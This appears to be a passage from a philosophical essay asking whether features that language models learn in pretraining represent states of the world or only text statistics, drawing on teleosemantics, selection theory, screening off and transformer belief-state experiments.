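Garson argues from the reasons for accepting the traditional selected-effects theory of function. The theory distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait is there, and allows for malfunction. A theory based on differential retention does the same. If a synapse was retained because it carried visual information, that explains why the synapse is there, and the synapse malfunctions if it later stops carrying that information. Garson concludes that anyone who accepts the traditional theory for these reasons has no principled ground for requiring reproduction.

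Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, apply this to representation by imagining a rat in a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red things and another to blue things, and each has a synapse onto a neuron that triggers feeding. Only eating red things brings a reward, so the synapse from the red-responsive neuron stays and the other disappears. The remaining synapse now has the function of causing feeding. On the usual version of teleosemantics its activation represents something edible, while on Karen Neander's version it represents something red. The two versions share the same account of what the synapse was selected for, so a theory of function alone does not determine the content.

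The philosopher Justine Kingsbury objects that differential retention is too common to create functions. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones, but hardness is not a function of rocks. Garson replies that the rocks are not a population in the required sense, because one rock's survival does not affect another's. Neander then asks him to imagine the rocks in a pile, where the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson answers with a measure called linkage, the number of pairs that affect each other's success divided by the number of possible pairs. In a pyramid of ten rocks, only rocks that touch affect each other, so 18 of the 45 possible pairs count and the linkage is 0.4. Synapses competing for one muscle fibre have a linkage close to 1, since one synapse's success means all the others fail.

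Garson admits that a cut-off such as 0.5 would be arbitrary, and says that being a population could instead be treated as a matter of degree. Garson and Papineau add that selection among neurons can be cumulative, because a successful neuron can grow new branches that compete in later rounds, whereas nothing similar happens to the rocks on the beach.

Do features in a network form a population? Features active at the same points in the text affect one another's growth because they share the same errors. In the two-scales example, the large feature leaves the small one with a tenth of the influence it would have had alone. This is competition in Garson's sense, and with only two features the linkage is 1. Features that are never active together may hardly affect each other, so the relevant population would be the features that could help predict the same tokens in the same contexts, not all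 the features in the network. Fading under weight decay is more like the erosion of a rock on the beach, because each weight shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the others.

Garson's requirement of competition excludes some forms of learning. Under Hebb's rule, a connection grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together, whatever effect this has. Garson holds that the rule alone creates no new functions. The update for w_y contains a similar term, 1_y · f, which is the coincidence of the feature with the token. But it also subtracts p(y) · f, and p(y) depends on what the feature and competing features already contribute. Unlike Hebb's rule, the update therefore depends on how the weights affect prediction.

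A harder case for Garson is a feature that has no rivals. His earlier paper *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson 2012) distinguished neural selection from neural construction, another way activity can shape the brain's connections. He was answering critics who thought the idea of neural selection was empty because any formation of synapses could be described as selection. Much of what gradient descent does is gradual construction. If the geographical feature grew without competing with other features, it would have no function on Garson's account, even if it grew because it lowered the loss.

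### Functions from feedback

Shea's account does not require competition. He counts a system's output as a stabilised function if producing it contributed to natural selection of systems that produce it, to the survival of an organism, or, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it again. He calls a stabilised function a task function if the system also produces the output robustly, in response to different inputs and under different conditions. Feedback can create task functions that evolution would not favour. For example, a rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain acquires such a function, although pressing the lever does not help it survive.

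Shea lists specific processes because a more general definition admits too much. Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is any consequence of it that explains why it is there. Suppose a leaking hose gives off a gas that knocks out everyone who comes to repair it. By Wright's definition, knocking people out would be the leak's function, because it explains why the leak persists, but it clearly is not. Shea's list includes learning from feedback, and the leak does not persist through learning.

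In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) applies Shea's reasoning to neural networks. He holds that training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. For example, AlexNet learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of its activity may be correlated with images of pandas, and because of that correlation, training tends to preserve the weights through which the pattern produces the label "panda". On this view, classifying images is a function of the network. Butlin describes a correlation with images of pandas and does not ask whether a correlation with pandas themselves also explains why the weights survived.

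Butlin treats the pretraining of language models as nearly the same process, since the actual next word supplies the correct answer. He argues that these models have functions but no goals. During pretraining, a model's outputs do not affect its later inputs, so it cannot learn to produce one output for the sake of a later one. A feature can still be useful beyond the next token. When a feature is active at a city's name, later computation can use that activity, and training uses the resulting errors to adjust the weights that produced the feature.

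Gradient descent is difficult to treat as feedback on past effects. The rat pressed the lever before it received the stimulation. But when w_y is zero, the feature has no effect on the score of y, and the first update still strengthens the weight because a small increase would have lowered the loss. This fits Shea's account badly, since he rejects accounts on which functions depend on the effects that something would have. He argues that there are too many such effects and that they do not explain why the thing exists. After the first update, however, the weight contributes to actual predictions, and if it had made them worse, later updates would have reversed the increase. Past effects can therefore help explain why the weight is still there, which is what H1 and H2 are about, even though they may not explain why it first grew.

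On Shea's account, the function belongs to an output of the whole system, such as giving a high probability to the token that occurs. A feature gets its content from the part it plays in explaining how the system achieves this. On Garson's account, the feature itself could have a function. Either account can supply the history that a teleosemantic theory needs without requiring reproduction, but neither establishes which of the feature's covariations mattered in that history.

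### The comparison through the Price equation

Evolutionary theory has a general formula for change in a population, the Price equation. Let z be the value of a trait and r an individual's relative fitness, with an average of 1. Then

change in average z = Cov(r, z) + E(r · Δz).

The first term is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second is the average difference in the trait between parents and offspring, with each parent weighted by its fitness.

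Frank, an evolutionary biologist, uses this equation to compare natural selection with methods of machine learning. He rewrites the covariance as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. If the population is bunched closely around its average, the slope becomes a gradient. Allowing for many traits at once and adding a term for noise gives what he calls the force-metric-bias law:

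Δθ = M · f + b + ξ.

In this formula, θ is the list of traits or weights, and f is the force, usually the gradient of performance (not a feature, as f was above). M is the metric, which rescales the force, b is the bias, and ξ is the noise. In natural selection, M contains the variances and covariances of the traits, while in gradient descent it is the step size, which is the same for every weight. Weight decay is part of b, and the random choice of batches produces ξ.

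To connect this with the update for w_y, imagine many copies of a network that differ slightly in that one weight. Let each copy leave descendants in proportion to exp(−loss). The Price equation then implies that the average weight changes by approximately

Var(w_y) · average[(1_y − p(y)) · feature],

which is the update without weight decay, with the variance in place of the step size. The formula involves two different covariances. One is between weight and fitness across the copies of the network, and the other is between feature and error across points in the text. An actual training run has only the second.

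The comparison shows that the two processes have the same mathematical form, but it does not show that gradient descent is selection. Frank calls his law a notational partition of change, and it also covers Newton's method for finding the maximum of a function and Bayesian updating. The Price equation also cannot distinguish "selection for" from "selection of", since two traits that always occur together in equal amounts have the same covariance with fitness.

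Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, criticises Frank's law for classifying algorithms without showing which evolutionary process could produce them. He starts instead from an asexual population whose members reproduce according to their fitness and whose offspring mutate at random. He proves that, while a lineage varies only slightly, its average moves up the gradient of the logarithm of fitness. Following a smaller part of the population at each generation then adds random drift, whose variance must be

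W = μ² · I − (V_next − V),

where μ² is the variance of the mutations, I is the identity matrix, and V and V_next are the variances of the tracked group before and after the step. With this noise added, gradient descent on batches of data becomes a faithful simulation of Darwinian evolution. Adam needs a further change to its momentum, the part of each step that carries over from earlier ones.

Grimmer's result shows more than a similarity between formulas, but ordinary training does not add the noise he specifies. Even if it did, the run would be simulating a lineage that does not exist, because no slightly different networks competed with the actual one and lost. The case for applying Sober's distinction to training therefore rests on the fact that updates depend on how each weight affects the loss. A property of a feature can help cause that effect or merely accompany it. This is the difference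 between selection for and selection of, with lower loss replacing reproduction as the standard of success.

### Features kept as by-products

A useless gene can spread through a population because it sits next to a useful one on a chromosome and the two are copied together. Gradient descent has no exact counterpart. It adjusts each weight according to that weight's own effect on the loss, so a weight with no effect isn't changed just because a neighbouring weight is useful. Useless features can still survive in other ways.

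One reason a feature can remain in a network is that nothing removes it. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify images by one of three properties. Before training, probes could already read the other two properties from the networks' activity. After training, the probes read them less well, but still better than chance. The small amount of weight decay used in training may have contributed to this decline, but the experiment did not separate its effect from that of reusing the same weights for the task.

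A feature can also depend on weights that training keeps for another purpose. Suppose a network has one useful feature for latitude and another for longitude. A probe could read off their sum, which rises towards the north-east, even if no later part of the network uses it. The sum counts as a feature because it is a direction in the network's activity, but it has no weights of its own that could decay, so it will last as long as the latitude and longitude features do.

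The by-product that matters for H2 is a property of a useful feature. The same weights make the geographical feature covary with both token statistics and location. So if only the covariation with token statistics helped to lower the loss, weight decay could not remove the covariation with location and leave the useful one in place.

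## Training depends on the world only through the text

The strongest argument for H2 starts from the fact that no term in an update represents a city's location. The location can affect an update only by affecting what people write. It is therefore hard to see how the geographical feature's covariance with location could be the reason training kept it.

### From the weather to an update

Let W be a state of the world, such as whether it rained in a certain town on a certain day. In a text about that day, let X be the part that the network receives as context and Y the next token. Rain makes the context more likely to mention puddles and the next token more likely to be "umbrella", so W influences both X and Y. X, Y and the network's weights determine the loss, so W can affect the loss only through X or Y.

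A training step is therefore a calculation of the form

new weights = g(old weights, X, Y, r),

where g stands for the training procedure and r for its random choices, such as the order of the documents. The old weights may bear traces of earlier weather, but only because earlier steps used text that the weather had influenced. The very first weights are random numbers. The finished network therefore depends on its starting weights, the random choices and the text, and on nothing else.

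Philosophers say that A screens off B from C if, given A, B makes no further difference to the probability of C. In pretraining, the text screens off the world from the update:

P(update | text, W) = P(update | text).

The people who assemble training data know about the world and may leave out a document because it is false, but this affects training only by changing the text. Williams points out that the most probable continuation of a passage may be false or incoherent, and that pretraining does not detect either flaw.

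### What the context is worth

Suppose that rain and no rain are equally likely, and that X and Y are single tokens, each either "wet" or "dry". The context matches the weather with probability 0.9, and the next token matches it with probability 0.8. The two tokens agree if both match the weather or both fail to, so the probability that they agree is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

A network that ignored the context could do no better than give each token a probability of 0.5, which costs one bit per prediction. (Bits measure the same loss with logarithms to base 2, so one bit is about 0.693 on the scale used earlier.) A network that uses the context can give 0.74 to the token that agrees with it. Its average loss is then

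−0.74 log₂ 0.74 − 0.26 log₂ 0.26 ≈ 0.827 bits,

so the context saves about 0.173 bits per prediction. Someone who knew the weather itself could save 0.278 bits, and the context would then add nothing. But the network's input does not include the weather.

A feature that is +1 after "wet" and −1 after "dry" matches the weather 90% of the time. At the start of training, when the network gives both tokens a probability of 0.5, the average product of this feature and the error about "wet" is 0.74 − 0.5 = 0.24. The update rule therefore increases the weight from the feature to "wet". Without weight decay, the weight stops growing when the network gives a probability of 0.74 to the token that agrees with the context.

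Three changes to the example show what this growth depends on.

- **The next token becomes a fair coin.** The context still matches the weather 90% of the time, so the feature tracks rain as well as before. But it no longer helps to predict the next token. The average product is zero, the context saves nothing, and the feature gains no weight.
- **The author never looks outside.** Someone in a windowless room picks "wet" or "dry" at random, then makes the next token agree with it 74% of the time. Each of the two agreeing pairs still has a probability of 0.37, and each of the two disagreeing pairs 0.13. The average product is 0.24 again, and training builds the same feature with the same influence. But the feature now matches the weather only half the time, which is no better than chance.
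- **The weather changes and the text does not.** Keep every document from the original example, and suppose that each wet day had been dry and each dry day wet. With the same starting weights and random choices, training produces the same network down to the last weight.

| Case | Context matches weather | Next token matches weather | Tokens agree | Saving in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.173 |
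| Next token is a fair coin | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Author never looks outside | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.173 |
| Weather swapped, text unchanged | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.173 |

The reduction in loss depends only on how often the tokens agree. The author in the windowless room is a realistic example. Williams observes that people often write about things that are absent, past, future or fictional, so words frequently occur without the things they refer to. Novelists, for instance, usually mention rain without regard to the actual weather.

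### The case for H2

The first two changes separate predicting text from tracking rain, as Sober's test separates a ball's size from its colour. When the author never looks outside, training keeps the feature because it still predicts text, though it doesn't track rain. When a fair coin flip decides the next token, the feature still tracks rain, but training gives it no influence because it doesn't help predict text. By Sober's test, there was selection for predicting text, and tracking rain was selected only because it accompanied predicting text.

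The general argument has two premises:

1. There was selection for distal tracking only if distal tracking made a difference to the updates once the text was settled.
2. Once the text is settled, nothing about the distal state makes a difference to the updates.

These premises imply that there was no selection for distal tracking. The second describes how pretraining works and is hard to dispute. The first is more open to question, since the weather did affect the updates through the text.

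*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* applies teleosemantics to the selection history of language models and reaches a similar conclusion, that the features of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics. On its account, later training redirects these features towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgements of a model's output. It also holds that a system can understand things without representations directed at the world, so H2 would not settle what language models can do.

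Williams recounts an older thought experiment with a related conclusion. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers in place of one of them. Bender and Koller thought the octopus could not connect the signals for "coconut" with coconuts. The screening-off argument doesn't need their intuition about what the octopus understands, because it concerns only what caused the updates.

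### Different generators of the same text

The windowless room is one of many arrangements that produce the same text. Let a be the probability that the context matches the weather and b the probability that the next token does. The tokens agree 74% of the time whenever

(2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 0.48.

The original example, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, satisfies this. So does a = 1 with b = 0.74, where the context always matches the weather, and a = 0.74 with b = 1, where the next token always matches it. The same feature would match the weather 90%, 100% or 74% of the time in these three cases, and no amount of text of this kind would be enough to tell them apart.

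Hidden Markov models extend the point to longer texts. A hidden Markov model has a set of internal states. At each step it produces a token and either changes state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees only the tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a model with three states that produces a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats this forever.

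Someone who knows how this machine works, but starts observing it at an unknown point, has to infer its state from the digits. At first, each state has a probability of one third. Suppose the first digit is 1. The state that always produces 0 cannot have produced it, and the state that always produces 1 is twice as likely to have produced it as the random state. The machine is therefore about to produce a random digit with probability two thirds, and a 0 with probability one third. If the next digit is 0, the machine is now equally likely to be in the state that always produces 0 or the state that always produces 1, so the third digit reveals which state it was in.

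The list of probabilities that an observer should give to the machine's states is called a belief state. If η is the present belief state and the next token is x, the new belief state is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**).

T(x) is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability that the machine, starting in the first, produces x and moves to the second. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, and dividing by this total makes the new probabilities sum to one.

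Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same text. For example, another model could have two copies of the state that always produces 0, and enter either one at random. Both copies produce a 0 and lead to the same next state. They could correspond to a real difference in the world, such as whether it is raining, but the digits would not reflect it, so training on the digits could not favour a feature that distinguishes the copies.

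Even the number of authors may be impossible to recover from the text. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves that any process that jointly produces two streams of symbols could have come from two agents responding to each other. One person writing both sides of a dialogue can therefore produce the same text as two people talking.

### Belief states in trained networks

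Although training cannot distinguish between these generators, Shai and colleagues expected a network to learn the belief states of a minimal generator, one with no redundant states such as the two copies. They tested this on transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

Their main test used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two. Each state has its own token, which the process produces with probability 0.85 after any step that ends in that state. Because the tokens are unreliable, an observer never becomes certain of the state. The possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, when plotted in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state.

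Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token, then fitted a linear probe from its activity to the correct belief states. The activity near the output had 64 dimensions, and a plane within it reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the probe on only 20% of the inputs and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

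A second process produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the transformer's representations of each pair of belief states. These distances matched the distances between the belief states themselves with an R² of 0.95, but the differences in next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The whole pattern appeared only when they combined the activity of all the layers.

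A distinction that makes no difference to the next token can still matter for a later one, so a network that lost it would eventually make worse predictions. The belief states of a minimal generator can also be defined without mentioning the generator, since two contexts lead to the same belief state if and only if every possible continuation has the same probability after both. Someone who accepts H2 would therefore expect a feature that encodes a belief state, because it sorts contexts by the text that is likely to follow them.

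Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on sequences of four tokens that a machine with a single quantum bit of memory could generate, but that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states could. The similarities between the networks' patterns of activity matched the similarities between the quantum bit's belief states with an R² of at least 0.99, compared with 0.42 to 0.56 for a classical approximation with finite memory. No quantum bit need exist for a network to acquire these features, because anyone can calculate the probabilities of the sequences with ordinary arithmetic and sample from them. The networks learned the belief states of another process just as well, though it has no finite classical or quantum generator and its minimal generator belongs to a hypothetical theory more general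 than quantum mechanics.

Shai and colleagues showed in 2024 that belief states were present in a network's activity, but not that the network used them. Ehrlich and colleagues tested whether a network does use them, on sequences from two interacting agents. Probes recovered each agent's belief state with an R² of at least 0.992. When they replaced one agent's belief state with the one a different sequence would have produced, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief state implied. They report that this did not work for every process they tried.

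*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) describes an experiment close to the rain example. A cause takes one of two equally likely values, and each of its two effects matches it with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which set of symbols is in use. One token for the cause and one for each effect appear in random order. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. After a token for one effect, the transformers' activity contained a direction that encoded a belief about the cause. Pushing the activity along that direction changed the predictions for the cause and the other effect together, by about the amounts the rules of probability require.

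Even so, Mohammadpour and Franke point out that one cannot determine the cause's precise role from the data. The same frequencies would result if one "effect" produced the "cause", which then produced the other effect. This further limit on what can be learned from text applies even though the cause had its own token here, unlike rain.

### When features match the generator

The screening-off argument implies that pretraining favours features according to how much they help predict text. Such a feature matches a state of the process that produced the text only if that state leaves a trace in the text and tracking it helps prediction.

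In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), a walker takes random steps on a grid and has to reach a fixed endpoint after 20 steps. Transformers that received only the list of moves developed features for the walker's position and the time elapsed. Together, these features contain all the information that past moves give about future ones. But unlike a city's location, the walker's position follows from the text by definition, because it is the sum of the moves so far.

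The same experiments show that the text does not fully determine the features. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, predicted the moves as well as the transformers but did not represent position and time at a separate stage. Features inside a transformer can also differ from belief states. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied transformers trained on versions of Mess3. The middle of the network added up separate contributions from earlier tokens. In one version, these contributions were multiplied by 0.55 with each step back. This produced a different fractal from that of the correct belief states, which appeared only after a later stage of processing.

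Networks also tend to learn some descriptions of a process rather than others. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined the outputs of five hidden processes into a single token, which had 432 possible values and did not show its five parts. A joint description of the processes needs 242 dimensions, while separate descriptions need only 10 in total. The transformer used about 11. When random noise made separate descriptions less accurate, transformers still learned them within a few hundred steps and learned more accurate ones only later. So what a network represents depends partly on its design and on how long it is trained, but the weather can still affect an update only by changing the text.

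These experiments used small networks and artificial sequences. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model trained on natural text. Nobody knows the correct hidden states for natural text, so Levinson searched for groups of features whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. He found 13 candidates. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, at least in part of the shape. None of the three random groups he used for comparison passed this test. Pushing the activity towards a corner also gave good results in only one candidate, and one random group scored nearly as well. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The corners of the candidate that did well on both tests seem to stand for first, second and third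 person, and most of the other candidates concern grammar or style. These hidden variables are properties of language rather than of the world the text describes.

Representing states of the world could still help a model predict text. Williams imagines a model that has to continue a passage by someone who knows little geography. The model might start from the true relations between countries and their capitals and then adjust for the kind of mistake such a person would make, or it might rely directly on which names tend to occur together. Pretraining would favour the first method only if it led to better predictions or was easier for the network to learn.

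## Whether causes behind the text can still be selected for

The screening-off argument assumes that tracking a distal state can explain why training kept a feature only if that state affected the updates by some route other than the text. Philosophers of biology have disputed a similar assumption, that genes can be selected for only if they affect reproduction other than through the body.

### Genes, bodies and offspring

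Genes affect how many offspring a deer leaves by affecting its body and behaviour. In the terms described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, the genes are replicators, which leave copies of themselves, and the deer is an interactor, which interacts with its environment. Brandon's *The Levels of Selection* (1982) separated the question about interactors from the question about replicators and used screening off to answer the first.

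Two deer with equally long legs have the same prospects of leaving offspring, whichever genes produced the legs. But if one of two genetically identical deer went hungry when young and grew short legs, their prospects differ. An organism's phenotype (its body and behaviour) therefore screens off its genotype from its reproductive success, but the genotype does not screen off the phenotype. Brandon concluded that selection acts directly on phenotypes and only indirectly on genotypes. He also suggested that when one event in a causal chain screens off an earlier one, the later event explains the outcome better. If so, the text would explain a feature's retention better than the world does.

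Sober challenged each of these uses of screening-off in *Screening-Off and the Units of Selection* (1992). Brandon still held in *Discussion: Reply to Hitchcock* (1997) that differences in phenotype, not genotype, should explain differences in reproductive success. McClamrock pointed out in *Screening-off and The Levels of Selection* (1995) that phenotypes may screen off genotypes simply because they come later in the causal chain. A car's throttle likewise screens off its accelerator pedal from the speed of the engine, but drivers still control the engine with the pedal.

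Sober's later work with William Roche treats screening off as normal in a causal chain. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, consider a dog that causes a pattern on someone's retina, which in turn causes a belief. They assume that the retinal pattern screens off the dog from the belief and also that the dog is a cause of the belief. If D is the distal cause, N the nearer one and R the resulting state, it follows that

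P(R | D) − P(R) = [P(N | D) − P(N)] · [P(R | N) − P(R)] / (1 − P(N)).

Both brackets are positive, so the distal cause still makes the state more likely. But it raises the probability by less than the nearer cause does, unless it makes the nearer cause certain. In the weather example, rain raises the probability that a feature responding to "wet" is active from 0.5 to 0.9, and the word raises it to 1. So on any theory that says a state represents whatever raises its probability most, the state represents the nearer cause. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, make this objection to theories that rely only on statistical dependence. On such a theory, a brain area that responds to faces would represent activity in an earlier part of the visual system.

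A property can be selected for even if something else screens it off from the outcome. A polar bear's body temperature screens off its coat from its survival, at least as far as warmth is concerned, yet there was selection for warm coats. If screening off ruled out selection, H2 would fail too, because there would have been no selection for covarying with token statistics. The gradient screens off the text from the update, since anyone who knows a network's old weights and the gradient can calculate the new weights without seeing the text.

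The first premise of the screening-off argument is therefore false as it stands. This does not establish H1, because a ball's colour also makes no difference once its size is given, and colour played no part in the selection. We still need to know whether tracking a city's location is more like the coat or the ball's colour.

### Why the context and the next token agree

A barometer predicts storms although its needle does not cause them. Low air pressure both moves the needle and causes the storm, and once the pressure is known, the needle reading adds no information about whether a storm will come. A sailor who never measures the pressure by other means might own many barometers and throw out every one that fails to predict storms. Given the needle readings and the storms, the pressure makes no further difference to which barometers the sailor keeps. Yet the sailor keeps those barometers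 because they track pressure, which is how they predict storms.

Pretraining resembles the sailor's procedure when a state of the world affects both the context and the next token. Suppose that a text is about a town that is equally likely to be in Norway or Sweden. The context contains three cues, say a surname, a river and a football club. Each fits the right country with probability 0.8, and they are independent of one another once the country is given. The next token fits the right country with probability 0.9 and depends on the cues only through the country. If a feature matches the country with probability m and the next token matches it with probability n, the feature and the token agree with probability

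½ + ½ (2m − 1)(2n − 1).

| Feature | Matches the country | Agrees with the next token | Saving in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows one cue | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.173 |
| Follows the majority of the three cues | 0.896 | 0.817 | 0.313 |
| Matches the country only by chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The authors' habits are the same in all three rows, and as long as they stay the same, a feature can predict the next token better only by matching the country better. The case of the author in the windowless room, in which training kept a feature that did not track rain, is not a counterexample, because it removed the weather's influence and also changed the author's habits, so that the author began to make the second token agree with the first. If the weather had stopped affecting the context and nothing had replaced it, the feature would have gained no weight. A barometer that secretly received forecasts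 by radio would also pass the sailor's test, but that does not show that pressure was irrelevant to the ordinary barometers.

The world also helps explain why a feature continues to agree with the next tokens in new text. A feature may match the next tokens in one batch by accident and gain some weight, but training on later batches will remove that weight. A feature lasts through thousands of batches only if something keeps making it match. A feature that tracks a town's location can keep matching because many passages are about the same town, which stays where it is.

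A defender of H2 can accept all of this and still deny that there was selection for tracking the country. They can say that the network only ever combines words, and that the country explains why combining them works. The philosopher Karen Neander's theory of perception suggests an answer. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* reports her view that if there was selection for a system's doing one thing by doing another, there was selection for both. Toads detect prey by responding to patterns of light, so there was selection for detecting prey and for responding to those patterns. By the same reasoning, there was selection for tracking the country and for responding to the three cues the network uses to track it.

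I think this reasoning is sound where its assumptions hold, but they are demanding. -- 

The next token would have to depend on the cues only through the country, but in real text it often depends on them directly. "Tower" follows "Eiffel" because the two words form a name, and a verb takes a plural ending because its subject is plural. Where the words themselves explain all of the correlation between the cues and the next token, no state of the world acts as a common cause the way air pressure does.

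### The frog's second route

The fly affects the frog's success by two routes. Its image on the retina triggers the tongue, and the fly then feeds the frog. The second route does not pass through the retina. A pellet could produce the same image and leave the frog hungry, so the image does not screen off the fly from the frog's success.

The world similarly affects the loss by a second route, through the next token. If the network's only cue points to Norway, the next token fits Norway with probability 0.74. That probability is 0.9 if the town really is in Norway and 0.1 if it is in Sweden. Only the context and the next token together therefore screen off the town's location from the loss.

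So far the network and the frog are alike, because the nutrients screen off the fly too. Once they are in the frog's gut, it no longer matters whether they came from a fly or an equally nutritious pellet. The retinal image corresponds to the context, the nutrients to the next token, and the fly to the town.

The network's case differs from the frog's in two ways. The frog's state helps bring about the meal, whereas the network's prediction cannot change the next token, which is already in the document. This matters little for the question about tracking, since the sailor's barometers do not affect the storms either. The more important difference is where the two routes separate. The frog's routes separate at the fly, and no later event lies on both. In pretraining, both routes usually run through the same author, who wrote the context and then the next token. If the author is mistaken about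 where the town is, the context and the next token will both fit the wrong country, and the network will do as well as before. The next token does provide a real second route, but that route may start from the author's mind rather than the town.

### Several cues for one snake

A state might also be about something beyond its nearest cause if several different cues can produce it. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* describes an argument for this that Dretske gave in 1986. Dretske conceded that if an organism has only one way of detecting something, as the magnetic bacteria do, there is no principled reason to say that its state is about the distant thing. But suppose an animal can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and both lead to the same internal state. Dretske argued that this state is about the snake, the common source of both cues, rather than about the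 image or the sound, since either cue can produce the state without the other.

One could object that the state is about the image *or* the sound. Dretske replied that some animals learn new cues. A kangaroo rat might learn to recognise rattlesnakes by smell as well, and later by something else. Any fixed list of cues would then describe the state only until the rat learned another, whereas the state would respond to rattlesnakes throughout.

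On Dretske's wording, the state seems to have both a constant content (the snake) and a changing one (the current list of cues). Garson thinks Dretske should have given a reason to prefer the constant one. Garson's reason is that the mechanism shared by the species has the function of responding to whatever cues the animal learns, and no shared mechanism has the function of responding to one particular list.

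Peter Schulte offered a related solution in 2018, based on perceptual constancy. A constancy mechanism keeps a perceptual state the same while the stimulation of the senses changes. In an example that Balthazar quotes, a toad's visual system responds in the same way to a prey-like object one centimetre high whether its image covers 2 degrees of the visual field or 32. No single type of image is always present when the response occurs, but the object is. Schulte added two conditions:

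- **Naturalness.** The state represents the least disjunctive of its normal causes, which excludes "this image or that image or that one".
- **Immediacy.** If several causes are equally natural, the state represents the nearest. Suppose that some insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads evolved to snap at red insects because toads need potassium. The toad's state then represents something red, not something rich in potassium.

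Garson objects that constancy is only one way of connecting many inputs with one state, and that Schulte's argument supports Dretske's more general account equally well. He also finds the naturalness condition ad hoc because it just forbids the unwanted answer, whereas Dretske points to a fact about how some animals learn. He thinks the potassium case concerns which property of the insect the toad represents, which is a different problem from distality. Garson allows that Schulte could defend the restriction to constancy by saying that the theory covers only perception, where each state belongs to a single sense. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) maintains that the criticisms fail, then examines the Dretskean alternative.

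Roche and Sober show why something like naturalness or learning is needed. Given the state, a distal cause can be more probable than any single nearer cause (about 0.68 against 0.63 in one of their examples). But a theory that always selects the most probable cause will select "X or Y" over X, because a disjunction is at least as probable as either part. They tested eight purely probabilistic theories, two of them equivalent, and 240 combinations. None solved both the problem of selecting the distal cause over nearer ones and the problem of selecting X over "X or Y". They found a further theory that solved both, but it depends on an odd measure that squares the probabilities, and it fails a slightly stricter test.

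Balthazar adds that the ability to respond to varied cues supports a distal target only if the cues also varied during selection. Otherwise, the one kind of cue that occurred was present on every occasion that contributed to selection, just as the distal object was. For a language model, this means the training data must have contained the variety. If a network learned a feature from English alone and the feature later responded to similar French words, those responses would not strengthen the case for a distal target.

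### One feature in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes features that respond to the same idea in different languages. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 model, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and these activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language and helped produce the right word in it. When the researchers replaced the activity for "small" with activity for "hot", the model moved towards words for "cold" in the language of the question.

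Dretske's argument applies naturally here. No English word can be the target of a feature that French and Chinese words activate equally well, and the network kept acquiring new cues during training. Under H2, the target would have to be something else that the cues share. Within a single language, a good candidate is the set of likely next tokens, which two phrases may have in common. In its simple form, this candidate fails across languages, because the next token is "large" in one language and "grand" in another.

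"Petit" may relate to other French words roughly as "small" relates to other English words, so the shared feature may covary with something more abstract, a word's place in the pattern of its language. This is a property of text, not just a list of cues. But the patterns of different languages match at least partly because their speakers write about similar things. The appeal to varied cues then depends on the common-cause argument to support selection for anything beyond the text.

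McClamrock's discussion of levels helps to show the limit of the appeal to varied cues. He points out that one can hold a higher-level property fixed and vary what realises it. A throttle that admits the same amount of air has the same effect on the engine, whether it is made of aluminium or plastic. Similarly, if a sentence keeps its meaning while its language changes, the feature for smallness stays active. This suggests that the feature responds to the sentence's meaning rather than its wording, but not that it responds to small objects. The question about opposites did not concern any small object, and much of the training text that mentions smallness is about absent or imaginary things. The varied sentences are reliably alike in that their authors were expressing the idea of smallness.

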